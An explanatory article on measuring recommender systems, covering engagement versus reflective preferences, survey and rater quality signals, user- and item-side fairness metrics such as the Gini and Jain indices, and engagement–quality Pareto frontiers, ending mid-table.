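Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. When a guest empties the bowl, the host can't tell from this whether the guest wants more or hopes that the host will put the bowl out of reach.

In their model, each user has an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". After each item, there is a probability p that system 1 takes over and the user moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides, and it leaves once it has had enough. Let n be the average number of items that system 2 wants, v the value of each of those items, and W the value of spending the same time elsewhere. Any items after that are worthless to the user, and system 1 adds p ÷ (1 − p) of them on average. This gives:

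net value of a visit = n × (v − W) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

With v = 1.2 and W = 1, two changes to a feed can look identical in the engagement data:

| | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed (p = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | +1.0 |
| More worthwhile feed (p = 0.5) | 13 | 1 | 14 | +1.6 |
| More tempting feed (p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | −2.0 |

Both changes make sessions 27% longer, but the tempting feed leaves users worse off than if they had not opened the app. In the model, system 2 also decides whether to open the app and can foresee this loss, so these users quit abruptly. The platform in the model wants to make users happy, and its only mistake is to assume that their behaviour reveals their preferences.

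*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses a model to show that users can steer a recommender by refusing tempting items, but only if they plan far enough ahead. Steering becomes much easier when users can send a signal that takes slight effort, such as an extra click, so hide buttons may help. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that platforms should measure reflective preferences separately, for example with surveys.

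Critics of this account hold that what people do is better evidence of their preferences than what they say. They can point to Cunningham's observation that people with engagement-ranked feeds keep coming back more than people with chronological ones. Stray accepts part of this argument, telling Hendrix that someone who returns over months or years is probably getting something out of the product. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, cite some direct evidence of benefit from a field experiment in which personalized rankings left consumers substantially better off than bestseller lists did, although the gains were uneven.

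Return visits are stronger evidence of quality than long sessions, because temptation can lengthen a session that the user regrets. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, users decide reflectively whether to return. How well retention measures quality therefore depends largely on whether people open apps deliberately. If they mostly open them out of habit, retention has the same weakness as clicks.

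Critics also object that rating quality is paternalistic, since someone at the platform decides what is good for users. Hendrix raised a version of this objection, suggesting that platforms were making "social engineering decisions". Ravi Iyer, who used to work at Meta, replied that ranking by engagement is also a choice. Publishers had told Meta that its incentives led them to publish things they were not proud of.

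Surveys are less open to this objection than raters, because users give their own opinions, but the platform still chooses the question. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a platform can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. They cite a claim by former Facebook employees that the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

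### The 2024 workshop

Cunningham and colleagues' paper came out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants. They represented seven large platforms, three universities and one institute, and some had worked at an eighth platform. The discussion was confidential, so the paper states what participants broadly agreed on and lists the public evidence for each proposition. The strength of that evidence varies:

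| Proposition | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Ranking by engagement raises time spent and retention | Strong. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter all ran experiments, though their engagement-ranked feeds also included quality terms |
| Giving weight to quality raises long-term retention | Moderate. It comes mainly from one experiment at Facebook and one at YouTube |
| Engaging items are often of lower quality | Many analyses, but mostly correlations. Participants thought the link was stronger for politics and health |
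| Approval from a varied audience indicates quality | Suggestive. It comes from Facebook comments and Twitter's crowd-written fact-checks |
| Using surveys in ranking raises retention | No clear public evidence, though several platforms reported a link privately |
| Ranking changes affect users' general well-being | Experiments usually found effects too small to detect |

In the YouTube experiment, lowering the rank of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos cut watch time by 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group. Much of the other evidence comes from leaked Facebook documents, so it may not apply to other services. The well-being result is also an average, so a 1% change across all users could be a 10% change for a tenth of them.

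### What 2025 and 2026 added

Meta has since published evidence on whether using surveys in ranking improves retention. Bakhshi and colleagues ran a 14-day A/B test of their ranking change. Reported content fell by 1.36%, and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. Sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026, so the effect on return visits was barely distinguishable from zero. The test was also too short to measure long-term retention.

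In Meta's 2026 test on Reels, which involved more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention but does not say by how much. The model behind this test uses the question about interests, which had not helped Bakhshi and colleagues predict next-day return. Answers to this question may therefore help a platform choose better videos even if they do little to predict whether a particular user will return the next day.

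Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, tested whether asking people adds anything to a good recommender. The film site MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen, and the study compared 551 of these guesses with the members' later ratings. The guesses correlated at 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and at most 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained. Adding the guesses to all the machine predictions cut the squared error by 26%. The advantage disappeared for old, heavily rated films, and members left 98.8% of the prompts unanswered. A platform would therefore gain most by asking about items on which it has little data.

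The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that using surveys to choose content is still far from widespread, partly because the answers are noisy. Pinterest is an exception. It uses surveys about inspiration and relevance to evaluate new models before launch.

### Ratings by language models

At the 2024 workshop, using language models as raters was still speculative, though participants expected it to be cheaper and faster than using people. Some companies now use them to rate relevance. Walmart's sponsored search team, for example, trains its retrieval system on labels from a language model. *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation* suggests that language models can also help judge accuracy. In that study, experts compared corrections without knowing how each was produced, and customized models could beat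 the crowd-written notes on X. This is evidence that models can find and explain false claims, but it doesn't show that they can judge whether a video is funny or worth someone's time.

A platform can test a model as it would test a new rater, by comparing its agreement with human raters to their agreement with each other. If kappa is 0.5 in both cases, the model agrees with a person about as well as another person does. The model's errors may still do more harm, because different people's errors partly cancel out when their ratings are averaged, while a single model may overrate every item of a certain kind. A recommender trained on its scores would then promote those items.

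### When users and raters disagree

Users may find false content informative, as with the vitamin video. Pew Research Center's *Users say they regularly encounter false and misleading content on social media* found that in many countries, the largest group of users considered social media more informative than other sources. This evidence is indirect because Pew asked about social media in general, not about particular false posts. Bhuiyan gives more direct evidence that ordinary people and experts differ in how credible they find the same news articles.

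Users and fact-checkers can disagree about which errors matter. One participant in *A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation* (2024) cared more about avoiding misinformation on spiritual topics than on politics or science, the topics fact-checkers usually examine.

Survey answers and rater scores usually agree. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook used predicted "worth your time" survey answers to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. Combining the two measures into one score would hide the cases where they disagree. A platform that keeps them separate can have people examine items that users rate highly and raters don't, to find out whether the users were misled or the raters' rules leave out something users value.

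## Measuring fairness to users and to items

A recommender can do well on clicks and quality while serving some users badly and rarely showing some creators' work. Unlike the quality of a video, a system's fairness can't be judged from a single recommendation, because it depends on what other users and items get. Researchers therefore usually score fairness to items across all users and items, as Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues note in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026).

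To measure fairness, a platform first has to decide to whom it wants to be fair. User-side fairness compares how well the system serves different users, and item-side fairness compares how much exposure different items or their makers get. On a job site, user-side fairness might mean that men and women get equally suitable adverts, and item-side fairness might mean that small employers' adverts appear as often as large employers'. The platform also has to choose whether to compare groups or individuals, and whether exposure should be equal or proportional to relevance. The same recommendations can be fair under one of these definitions and unfair under another.

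### The gap between groups of users

The simplest user-side metric is the difference in average accuracy between two groups:

user gap = |average accuracy in group 1 − average accuracy in group 2|

*Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Wang and Ge, 2026) studies how fake accounts can widen the gap in recommendation quality between two groups of users. It measures the gap as the difference in NDCG, precision or F1. If precision is 0.30 for one group and 0.24 for the other, the gap is 0.06, which means the first group gets six more relevant items in every 100 recommendations.

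Precision will tend to be lower for occasional users even if the system ranks items equally well for everyone, because they have fewer choices in the hidden part of the log. On a list of ten, a user with two hidden choices can have a precision of at most 0.2, while a user with six can reach 0.6. NDCG avoids this problem because it compares each list with the best possible list for that user.

Noise also inflates the measured gap in accuracy between groups, because an absolute difference can't be negative. If the system serves two groups of 100 users equally well, and accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 between users, the measured gap will still average about 0.03. The absolute value also doesn't show which group is ahead, so a lead of 0.06 for men could become an equal lead for women without changing the metric.

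Comparing one attribute at a time can miss a gap altogether. In this invented case, the four groups are equally large:

| Precision | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 40 and over | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| All ages | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

A recommender can serve women and men equally well on average, and do the same across age groups, yet give younger women and older men much worse recommendations than other users. In the doctoral thesis *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, which examines more than 29 fairness measures, Rampisela (2025) found that fairness scores for user groups worsened as more attributes defined the groups. Some of that may be noise, since averages are less reliable for smaller groups.

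A gap in recommendation quality between user groups is not always unfair. Rampisela cites an argument that paying users should get better recommendations than non-paying ones because they spend money on the service. The formula only measures the gap, so the platform has to decide which gaps are acceptable.

### Differences between individual users

Two groups can have similar averages even when the system serves many people in both groups badly. In an example from Rampisela's thesis, a group of 11 users has an average NDCG of 0.546 and a group of 901 has 0.471. The Gini index, or Gini coefficient, is 0 when everyone gets equally accurate recommendations. In this example it is only 0.037 between the two groups, but 0.446 across all 912 users.

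Rampisela picked these groups by hand to illustrate the problem, but tests of eight recommenders on three datasets showed the same problem. Group scores looked better than individual scores no matter how the thesis divided the users. The fairest model for groups was not reliably the fairest for individuals, so a platform needs to check both.

An individual score raises a different difficulty, because some people's tastes are harder to predict. Rampisela's solution, called pairwise user unfairness, gives more weight to differences between similar users:

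pairwise user unfairness = average over all pairs of users of (similarity × difference in accuracy)

Suppose two jazz fans have a similarity of 0.9 and NDCG scores of 0.8 and 0.2. The pair contributes its similarity times the difference in NDCG, which is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the second user listened mainly to podcasts and the similarity were 0.1, the pair would contribute 0.06. An older measure compares the items recommended to similar users instead of the accuracy of their recommendations. Two identical lists would count as fair under that measure even if only one of the users liked the list.

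Weighting by similarity fits the usual definition of individual fairness, which is to treat similar people similarly, but researchers disagree on how to measure similarity. If the measure relies on past behaviour, users whom the system has served badly may have short, unusual histories. The system would then count them as unlike everyone else and give little weight to the poor service they receive.

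### How evenly the system shows items

Item-side metrics start from a count of how often each item appears. Suppose ten users get two recommendations each from a catalogue of four items. Item A appears 10 times, B 6 times, C 3 times and D once, so every user gets A and one other item. A new version shows each item 5 times. In the formulas below, n is the number of items and p is an item's share of the 20 impressions:

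| Measure | Formula | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | items shown at least once ÷ n | 1 | 1 |
| Gini index | Σ (2j − n − 1) × exposure of item j ÷ (n × total exposure) | 0.375 | 0 |
| Jain index | (total exposure)² ÷ (n × Σ exposure²) | 0.68 | 1 |
| Entropy | −Σ p log p, with n as the base of the logarithm | 0.82 | 1 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | Σ p² | 0.365 | 0.25 |

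Higher values mean more equal exposure for coverage, the Jain index and entropy, and lower values mean more equal exposure for the other two. To compute the Gini index, an analyst sorts the items from least to most shown and numbers them j = 1 to 4. The analyst multiplies their exposures of 1, 3, 6 and 10 by −3, −1, 1 and 3 and adds the results to get 30. Dividing by the number of items times the total exposure gives 30 ÷ (4 × 20) = 0.375.

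Coverage is 1 in both versions because it counts an item shown once the same as an item shown ten times. Some researchers therefore set a minimum number of impressions. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (2026) leaves the minimum adjustable, and *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) counts only items that appear at least five times. With a minimum of five, coverage is 0.5 in the old version and 1 in the new one. The Gini index also has more than one definition. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* divides by n − 1 instead of n, which gives 0.5 instead of 0.375. The two formulas give almost the same result for a catalogue of thousands of items.

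The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is a measure of market concentration from economics. Its reciprocal is the number of equal participants that would give the same concentration. The old version has an index of 0.365, so its exposure is as concentrated as if 1 ÷ 0.365 = 2.7 items shared it equally. Dividing 2.7 by the four items in the catalogue gives the Jain index, so the two measures always give the same ranking when versions of a recommender are compared on fairness to the same set of items.

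Economists often multiply the index by 10,000. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration in AI supply chains, notes that US merger guidelines treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. That threshold is not a useful guide for a recommender, because four items with equal exposure score 2,500.

The Gini and Herfindahl-Hirschman indices can rank the same distributions differently. If the four items appear 10, 4, 3 and 3 times, the Gini index is 0.275 and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 0.335. If they appear 8, 7, 4 and 1 times, the values are 0.300 and 0.325. The first pattern is fairer by the Gini index but less fair by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares the shares and so gives more weight to the most-shown item. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) warns that a comparison based on one metric may reflect that metric's sensitivity to one end of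 the distribution.

Such disagreements seem to be uncommon among real models. When Rampisela ranked seven recommenders from most to least fair, most pairs of exposure measures gave similar orders, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.71 on music data and 0.81 on film data. To find which of its models spreads exposure most evenly, a platform can usually choose one measure and report coverage beside it.

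### Positions, makers and groups of items

Simple counts give every position the same weight, although people see the top of a list more often. Many metrics therefore weight each impression by its position. With the discount that NDCG uses, an impression counts as 1 in position 1 and 0.63 in position 2. If item A always comes first in the old version, the Gini index rises from 0.375 to 0.46. The new version, which was perfectly equal by simple counts, has an index of 0.11 if A and B always come first and C and D always come second.

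To measure fairness to makers, an analyst adds up the exposure of each maker's items. If one maker owns A, B and C and another owns D, the first gets 75% of the exposure in the new version. The Gini index of exposure is then 0 across items but 0.25 across the two makers. Whether this is unfair is debatable, since the maker with more exposure also supplies three of the four items.

Platforms can also compare groups of items, such as those by new and established makers. If C and D are by new makers, the new makers' share of exposure rises from 20% in the old version to 50% in the new one. A version that showed A and B 5 times each, C 10 times and D 0 times would also give new makers 50%. But its Gini index would be 0.375, the same as in the old version, because C would get all of the new makers' exposure.

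### Exposure in proportion to relevance

Equal exposure gives every creator a chance, but it also gives a dull video as many impressions as an excellent one. A platform may prefer to give items exposure in proportion to their relevance. *What's in a Query* (2025) explains that a single ranking can rarely do this, because attention usually falls from one position to the next at a different rate than relevance does.

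Suppose an employer is looking at two job applicants, whose shares of relevance are 60% and 40%. The applicant in position 1 gets 70% of the attention and the one in position 2 gets 30%, so neither order gives them attention in proportion to their relevance. *Equity of Attention* (2018) proposed adding up attention and relevance over a series of rankings. If the more relevant applicant comes first in three of every four searches, that applicant's average attention is (3 × 70% + 30%) ÷ 4 = 60% and the other's is 40%, which matches their relevance.

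The corresponding metric is the inequity of amortized attention, where "amortized" means spread over many rankings. A simple version uses each item's share of the total:

inequity = (1 ÷ n) × Σ |share of attention − share of relevance|

Suppose items A to D have relevance shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and every impression gets equal attention. In the old version, their shares of attention are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, so the inequity is (0.10 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.05) ÷ 4 = 0.05. In the new version, every item's share is 0.25, so the inequity is 0.10. The new version is perfectly fair by the Gini index, but twice as unfair as the old one by this metric.

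Rampisela found a similar conflict in music data from Last.fm. Re-ranking one model's lists to spread exposure lowered the Gini index from 0.87 to 0.73, but raised a version of the inequity score from 0.75 to 0.89. NDCG fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The tests used one list per user, so later rankings could not make up for unequal attention. In this setting, the inequity score tended to favour the same models as accuracy scores did, so it added little information beyond NDCG.

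The relevance figures may also be wrong. They often come from the recommender's own predictions, which can underestimate items that few users have seen. If the model puts D's share of relevance at 0.05 instead of 0.10, then D's 5% of exposure in the old version looks proportionate, and the metric fails to detect the popularity bias. Rampisela adds that scores based on different models' predictions are not comparable. A platform can reduce the problem by estimating relevance from a small share of randomly ordered impressions or from raters' judgments.

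### When items gain and users lose

The new version also affects the users. Suppose the platform keeps the same proportions of exposure over many visits and measures average precision in two groups:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of item exposure | 0.375 | 0 |
| Precision in group 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Precision in group 2 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| User gap | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Item-side fairness improves, but the user gap grows by half. This could happen if more people in group 2 wanted item A, which the new version shows half as often. Both groups get less accurate recommendations, but group 2 loses four times as much precision as group 1. If the platform tracked only coverage and the user gap, it would see the wider user gap but miss the improvement for items, because coverage is 1 in both versions.

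### Scores that cannot reach their limits

The Gini index supposedly runs from 0 to 1, so 0.375 looks moderately fair. But no recommender in the example could score above 0.5, because a user can't get the same item twice on one list. The most unequal result is to show everyone the same two items. For lists of k items from a catalogue of n:

highest possible Gini index = 1 − k ÷ n

Rampisela calls the failure to reach a stated limit "non-realisability" and corrects for it by rescaling:

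corrected Gini index = (Gini index − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

The old version's corrected score is 0.375 ÷ 0.5 = 0.75, so its inequality is three quarters of the maximum possible.

The limits also depend on list length. Suppose the platform adds a third recommendation to every user's list, and A, B, C and D now appear 10, 10, 9 and 1 times. The Gini index falls from 0.375 to 0.23, which makes exposure look fairer, although D still gets only one impression. With three items per list, however, the index can only lie between 0.03 and 0.25, so the corrected score rises from 0.75 to 0.92, meaning that exposure is now closer to the most unequal result possible. Platforms should therefore compare versions at the same list length.

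A large catalogue causes the opposite problem. If the ten users each received two recommendations from a catalogue of 40 items, at least 20 items would get no exposure. Coverage could not exceed 0.5, and the Gini index could not fall below 0.5. Under the corrected scores, recommending 20 different items once each would count as the fairest possible result. That is a reasonable way to judge a ranking algorithm, but uncorrected coverage better describes the situation of the makers of the other 20 items, who still get no exposure.

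These corrections change little when lists are short, the catalogue is large and there are enough impressions for every item. On the Last.fm data, with lists of ten from 2,823 items, the correction only changed one model's Gini index from 0.781 to 0.775. The corrections matter more for a service with few items, such as a site that recommends insurance. Rampisela's corrections assume that the system can show any item to any user. If the system leaves out items that a user has already bought or watched, the true limits are slightly different.

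Rescaling doesn't make different measures comparable. For the same model on the Last.fm data, the corrected scores were 0.76 for entropy, 0.68 for coverage and 0.13 for the Jain index, although all three supposedly run from 0 (least fair) to 1 (fairest). The Jain index can be strict. In a test with artificial data, Rampisela gave 1,000 users the same ten items and then gradually replaced them with items that nobody else had. When nine of every ten recommendations were unique, coverage and entropy had reached about 0.9, but the Jain index was still close to 0 because every user still got one item in common. A target such as "fairness above 0.7" therefore means little without a named measure.

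Relevance-based measures can be even more misleading. On film ratings from MovieLens, the original inequity score was below 0.01 for every model, which looks almost perfectly fair. After correction, it ranged from 0.83 to 0.91. The original score was so low because it averages over the whole catalogue, and most films are neither relevant nor recommended to a given user, so they contribute a difference of zero.

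Some measures of fairness to items can fail to give a useful score. The usual entropy formula takes the logarithm of each item's share of impressions, so it is undefined if any item is never shown. This happened in every one of Rampisela's tests of seven recommenders on six datasets. The solution is to add up only the items that were shown. Another measure counts the items that get at least an equal share of impressions, rounded down to a whole number. When there are more items than impressions, that share rounds down to zero, so every item counts and every recommender gets a perfect score.

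Rampisela recommends using the original measures only to compare models, and the corrected ones to judge how close a model is to the fairest or least fair result possible. For the exposure measures, the correction never changed the order of the models, so a platform that only wants to pick the fairest of several models at one list length doesn't need the correction.

### Gaps that close because service got worse

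A platform can close the user gap by harming the group it serves better. If precision falls from 0.30 to 0.22 in group 1 and from 0.24 to 0.22 in group 2, the gap shrinks from 0.06 to 0. The platform then looks perfectly fair by this measure, although both groups get worse recommendations. If precision instead rises to 0.40 in group 1 and 0.30 in group 2, the gap widens to 0.10, although both groups get better recommendations.

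Some people would still object to the second change, for example on a job site, where applicants compete. If better recommendations help men apply sooner, women may lose jobs even though their own recommendations have improved. On a music service, by contrast, a better playlist for one listener doesn't harm another. The gap alone isn't enough to judge such cases, so a platform should also report each group's accuracy.

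Item-side scores have a similar weakness. A system that recommended items at random would give all items almost equal exposure over many users, so its Gini index would be close to 0, but its recommendations would be nearly useless. An exposure metric is therefore only informative alongside a measure of accuracy or quality.

### Missing and wrong group labels

To compute a group gap, a platform has to know who belongs to which group. Many users never state their gender or ethnicity, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose the true precision is 0.30 in group 1 and 0.24 in group 2, but only 40% of group 2 state their group. If precision is 0.27 for those users and 0.22 for the rest of group 2, the platform will measure a gap of 0.03 instead of 0.06. Collecting more data from users who state their group won't correct the error.

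Some platforms may guess the missing labels from names or behaviour. Random mistakes mix the groups and make the gap look smaller. If the groups are equally large and 20% of the labels in each are wrong, the averages become:

group 1: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.288

group 2: 0.8 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.252

The measured gap is 0.036, which is 60% of the true gap of 0.06. An analyst who knows the error rate can divide by 0.6 to recover the true gap, but only if classification errors are unrelated to how well the system serves users. They may well be related, because users with short histories are hard both to classify and to recommend items to.

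A recommender can treat groups differently even when its training data contains no group labels because, as Rampisela points out, other data may carry the same information. A platform that deletes the labels altogether also loses its means of detecting this. Individual measures, such as the Gini index of accuracy across users, need no labels. They can show that the system serves some people much worse than others, but not whether those people belong to the same group.

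## Comparing engagement with quality or fairness on one frontier

Once a platform has measured engagement, quality and fairness, it can plot any two of them on a chart, with one point for each version of its recommender. Suppose it has tested five versions and measured CTR and the share of surveyed users who call a post worth their time:

| Version | CTR | "Worth your time" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0% | 60% |
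| B | 5.6% | 52% |
| C | 4.4% | 66% |
| D | 4.8% | 55% |
| E | 5.2% | 50% |

No tested version beats A, B or C on both metrics. These three versions make up the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where improving one metric means worsening the other. Switching from A to B moves the platform along the frontier and is a trade-off, because it gains 0.6 points of CTR and loses 8 points of satisfaction. Switching from D to A moves the platform onto the frontier and improves both metrics.

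Switching from A to E also raises CTR and lowers satisfaction, but B has both higher CTR and higher satisfaction than E. A platform willing to give up satisfaction for clicks would therefore do better with B. When one metric rises and another falls, a platform can't tell whether the loss was necessary unless it knows what other versions could achieve.

Engineers usually check whether two goals conflict by changing a weight in the model or the ranking score and measuring both metrics at each setting. *Aligning Performance with Contribution* (2026) did this with 100 combinations of two fairness weights for one model trained on MovieLens film ratings. NDCG peaked at 0.344 with almost no weight on fairness and fell by about 5–10% with strong weights, so there was a trade-off for that model and dataset.

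A frontier covers only the versions someone has tried. If a new model reaches a CTR of 5.3% and 62% satisfaction, it beats A and moves the frontier outwards. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes such a change at Netflix, where viewing became less concentrated while engagement rose. Better data can have the same effect. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax models, cites cases where researchers improved accuracy and fairness together by collecting more data or correcting for bias in the data they had.

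Some versions also reach the frontier by luck, since the best of many noisy measurements tend to be overestimates. Platforms should therefore measure the frontier versions again on fresh data. They should also state which fairness score they plot, because Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) found in *Stairway to Fairness* that recommendations that are very fair to groups can be very unfair to individuals.

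### Deriving the frontier from a correlation

A platform can estimate the shape of its frontier before testing new versions. Cunningham (2023), in *Thinking About Tradeoffs?*, derives the shape from the correlation between engagement and quality across the items the system could show.

Suppose each candidate item has a predicted engagement e and a predicted quality q, both measured in standard deviations from the average candidate. Their correlation is ρ. The system gives each item a score of e + wq, where w is the weight on quality, and shows the 10% of items with the highest scores. If e and q follow a joint normal distribution, the derivation takes three steps:

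1. The standard deviation of the score is √(1 + w² + 2ρw).
2. The top 10% of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the average score of the shown items is 1.755 × √(1 + w² + 2ρw).
3. An item's expected engagement is its score times the covariance of e with the score, 1 + ρw, divided by the variance of the score. For quality, the covariance is w + ρ.

Combining these steps gives the average engagement and quality of the shown items:

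engagement = 1.755 × (1 + ρw) ÷ √(1 + w² + 2ρw)

quality = 1.755 × (w + ρ) ÷ √(1 + w² + 2ρw)

Each weight gives one point on the frontier:

| Weight on quality | Engagement (ρ = −0.3) | Quality (ρ = −0.3) | Engagement (ρ = +0.6) | Quality (ρ = +0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (engagement only) | 1.76 | −0.53 | 1.76 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.53 | 0.36 | 1.68 | 1.42 |
| 1 (equal weights) | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
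| Quality only | −0.53 | 1.76 | 1.05 | 1.76 |

When the correlation between engagement and quality is −0.3, ranking by engagement alone selects items of below-average quality. Weighting the two equally avoids this but gives up 41% of the engagement gain. When the correlation is +0.6, equal weighting gives up only about 11% of the gain, because the most engaging items are mostly good.

These percentages refer to the gain over an average candidate, not to total clicks. Suppose candidates have an average predicted CTR of 4%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Their average satisfaction, the share of users who would call them worth their time, is 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the correlation between the two is −0.3, ranking by engagement alone gives a CTR of 5.8% and 45% satisfaction. Weighting them equally gives 5.0% and 60%, so the platform loses about one click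 in eight.

Eliminating w from the two formulas gives the equation of an ellipse:

engagement² − 2ρ × engagement × quality + quality² = 1.755² × (1 − ρ²)

The frontier is the part of this ellipse between the engagement-only point and the quality-only point. Cunningham calls a frontier tight if changing the weight hardly changes the outcome, and loose if changing the weight changes the outcome a lot. High positive correlations produce tight frontiers, so the exact weight matters little when the correlation is +0.6.

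The shape of the ellipse also means that a system ranking by engagement alone can improve quality slightly with very little loss of engagement. At any point on the frontier, a small increase in quality reduces engagement by w times that increase, and w is zero when the system ranks by engagement alone. With a correlation of −0.3, a weight of 0.3 raises the average quality of the shown items from −0.53 to 0 and reduces the engagement gain by less than 5%. Similarly, a platform that ranks by quality alone can gain engagement with little loss of quality.

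The correlation depends on how the platform measures quality. Cunningham judges that predicted engagement usually correlates negatively with objective quality, such as whether a headline is misleading, and positively with users' survey answers. A chart with survey answers on the quality axis may therefore show almost no conflict, while a chart with raters' scores for the same items shows a large one. Cunningham gives only the signs of these correlations, based on his own experience and a mix of published and leaked analyses, so a platform has to estimate their size itself.

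### Which items to include in the correlation

Platforms can easily get the correlation between engagement and quality wrong by calculating it from items that users saw. Cunningham warns that a ranking that penalizes low quality creates a negative correlation among the shown items even if there is none among the candidates, because a low-quality item is shown only if it is unusually engaging.

This effect can be large. In the normal model, if engagement and quality are uncorrelated among the candidates and the system shows the top 10% by an equally weighted sum of the two, their correlation among the shown items is −0.71. A correlation of +0.6 among the candidates becomes −0.19. A platform that relied on its impression logs would conclude that it faced a difficult trade-off when it hardly faced one. The platform should instead use the predictions for all eligible candidates, which the ranking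 model already computes.

### How better predictions move the frontier

The frontier in the example uses predicted quality, which may be much less accurate than predicted engagement. One platform reported at the 2024 workshop that its predictions of survey answers had a correlation of 0.2 with the actual answers. At that correlation, selecting the top 10% by predicted quality raises actual quality by only 0.2 × 1.755 = 0.35 standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.3, the gain would be 0.53 standard deviations.

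A better model separates good items from bad ones more clearly, so its calibrated predictions vary more. The platform can then get more quality for the same engagement, or more engagement for the same quality, which Cunningham describes as stretching the frontier. This supports Cunningham and colleagues' view that signals other than engagement could improve outcomes for both platforms and society.

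The same mathematics applies to a set of experiments if their effects on two metrics are additive and jointly normal with mean zero. If most experiments that raise engagement also raise quality, the platform will release much the same ones whichever metric it prefers. Cunningham expects looser trade-offs at higher levels of a company, because managers can move engineers from a team that mainly raises engagement to one that mainly raises quality. He argues this with sketches of ellipses and says he has not derived it.

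### The weights that best predict retention

The frontier shows which combinations are possible but not which one to choose. If the platform's main aim is retention, it can derive the weights from three correlations. Let a be the correlation between an item's predicted engagement and its effect on retention, b the correlation between its predicted quality and that effect, and ρ again the correlation between engagement and quality. With every quantity in standard deviations, Cunningham's formula is:

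expected effect on retention = [(a − ρb) × e + (b − ρa) × q] ÷ (1 − ρ²)

The terms in front of e and q are the best ranking weights. For example, if a is 0.3:

| ρ | b | Weight on engagement | Weight on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| +0.6 | 0.1 | 0.38 | −0.13 |

In the first row, quality gets 58% as much weight as engagement. Compared with ranking by engagement alone, these weights raise the average effect on retention by 20%, from 0.53 to 0.63 standard deviations. They also reduce the engagement gain by 17%, so a team that judged the change by clicks would reject it.

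In the second row, quality has no correlation with retention but should still get a positive weight. Among equally engaging items, the better ones do more for retention. Better items are also less engaging on average, and this offsets their benefit in the overall correlation.

The third row shows the reverse. Quality correlates positively with retention only because better items are also more engaging. Among equally engaging items, higher quality goes with lower retention, so a platform that cared only about retention would penalize quality. Any positive weight on quality would need another justification, such as avoiding harm to users.

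Nobody can directly observe how much one item contributes to retention, so platforms have to infer a and b from long experiments with different weights. If ranking by engagement keeps more users than an unranked feed, a is positive. If adding a small weight on quality keeps still more users, the formula's weight on quality is positive too. A single experiment of this kind gives the sign of the weight but not its best size.

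### Where the normal model fails

The derivation assumes that the system always shows the same number of items. This conflicts with using retention as an outcome, since users who leave see fewer items. Cunningham suggests treating the other outcomes as short-term effects or as averages per impression. Averages per impression have the same weakness as CTR, since they can rise while the total falls.

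It also assumes that the predictions are calibrated and that the effects of items add up. In a real feed, five similar videos in a row may be worth much less than the sum of their separate scores. Rules that limit repetition can also stop the system from showing exactly the items with the highest scores.

The assumption of a normal distribution matters less for the frontier's general shape. Cunningham simulated several other distributions, some with sharper peaks and some with flat tops, and the frontiers were egg-shaped and fairly close to ellipses. But real engagement can be far more lopsided. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) reports that more than 80% of examples in data from Pinterest had at most one engagement. For such data, the average of the top 10% may be far from 1.755 standard deviations above the mean.

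A platform that logs its predictions for every candidate doesn't need to assume a normal distribution. It can re-rank the logged candidates with different weights, take the top 10% each time and average their predicted engagement and quality. The result still depends on calibrated predictions and additive effects.

### Why averaging two scores misleads

Many teams would prefer a single number to a chart, and the obvious one is the average of the two scores. Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*, illustrate the problem with three invented models. They compare each model's average with its distance from a target halfway along the frontier:

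| Model | Average of relevance and fairness (higher is better) | Distance to the target (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
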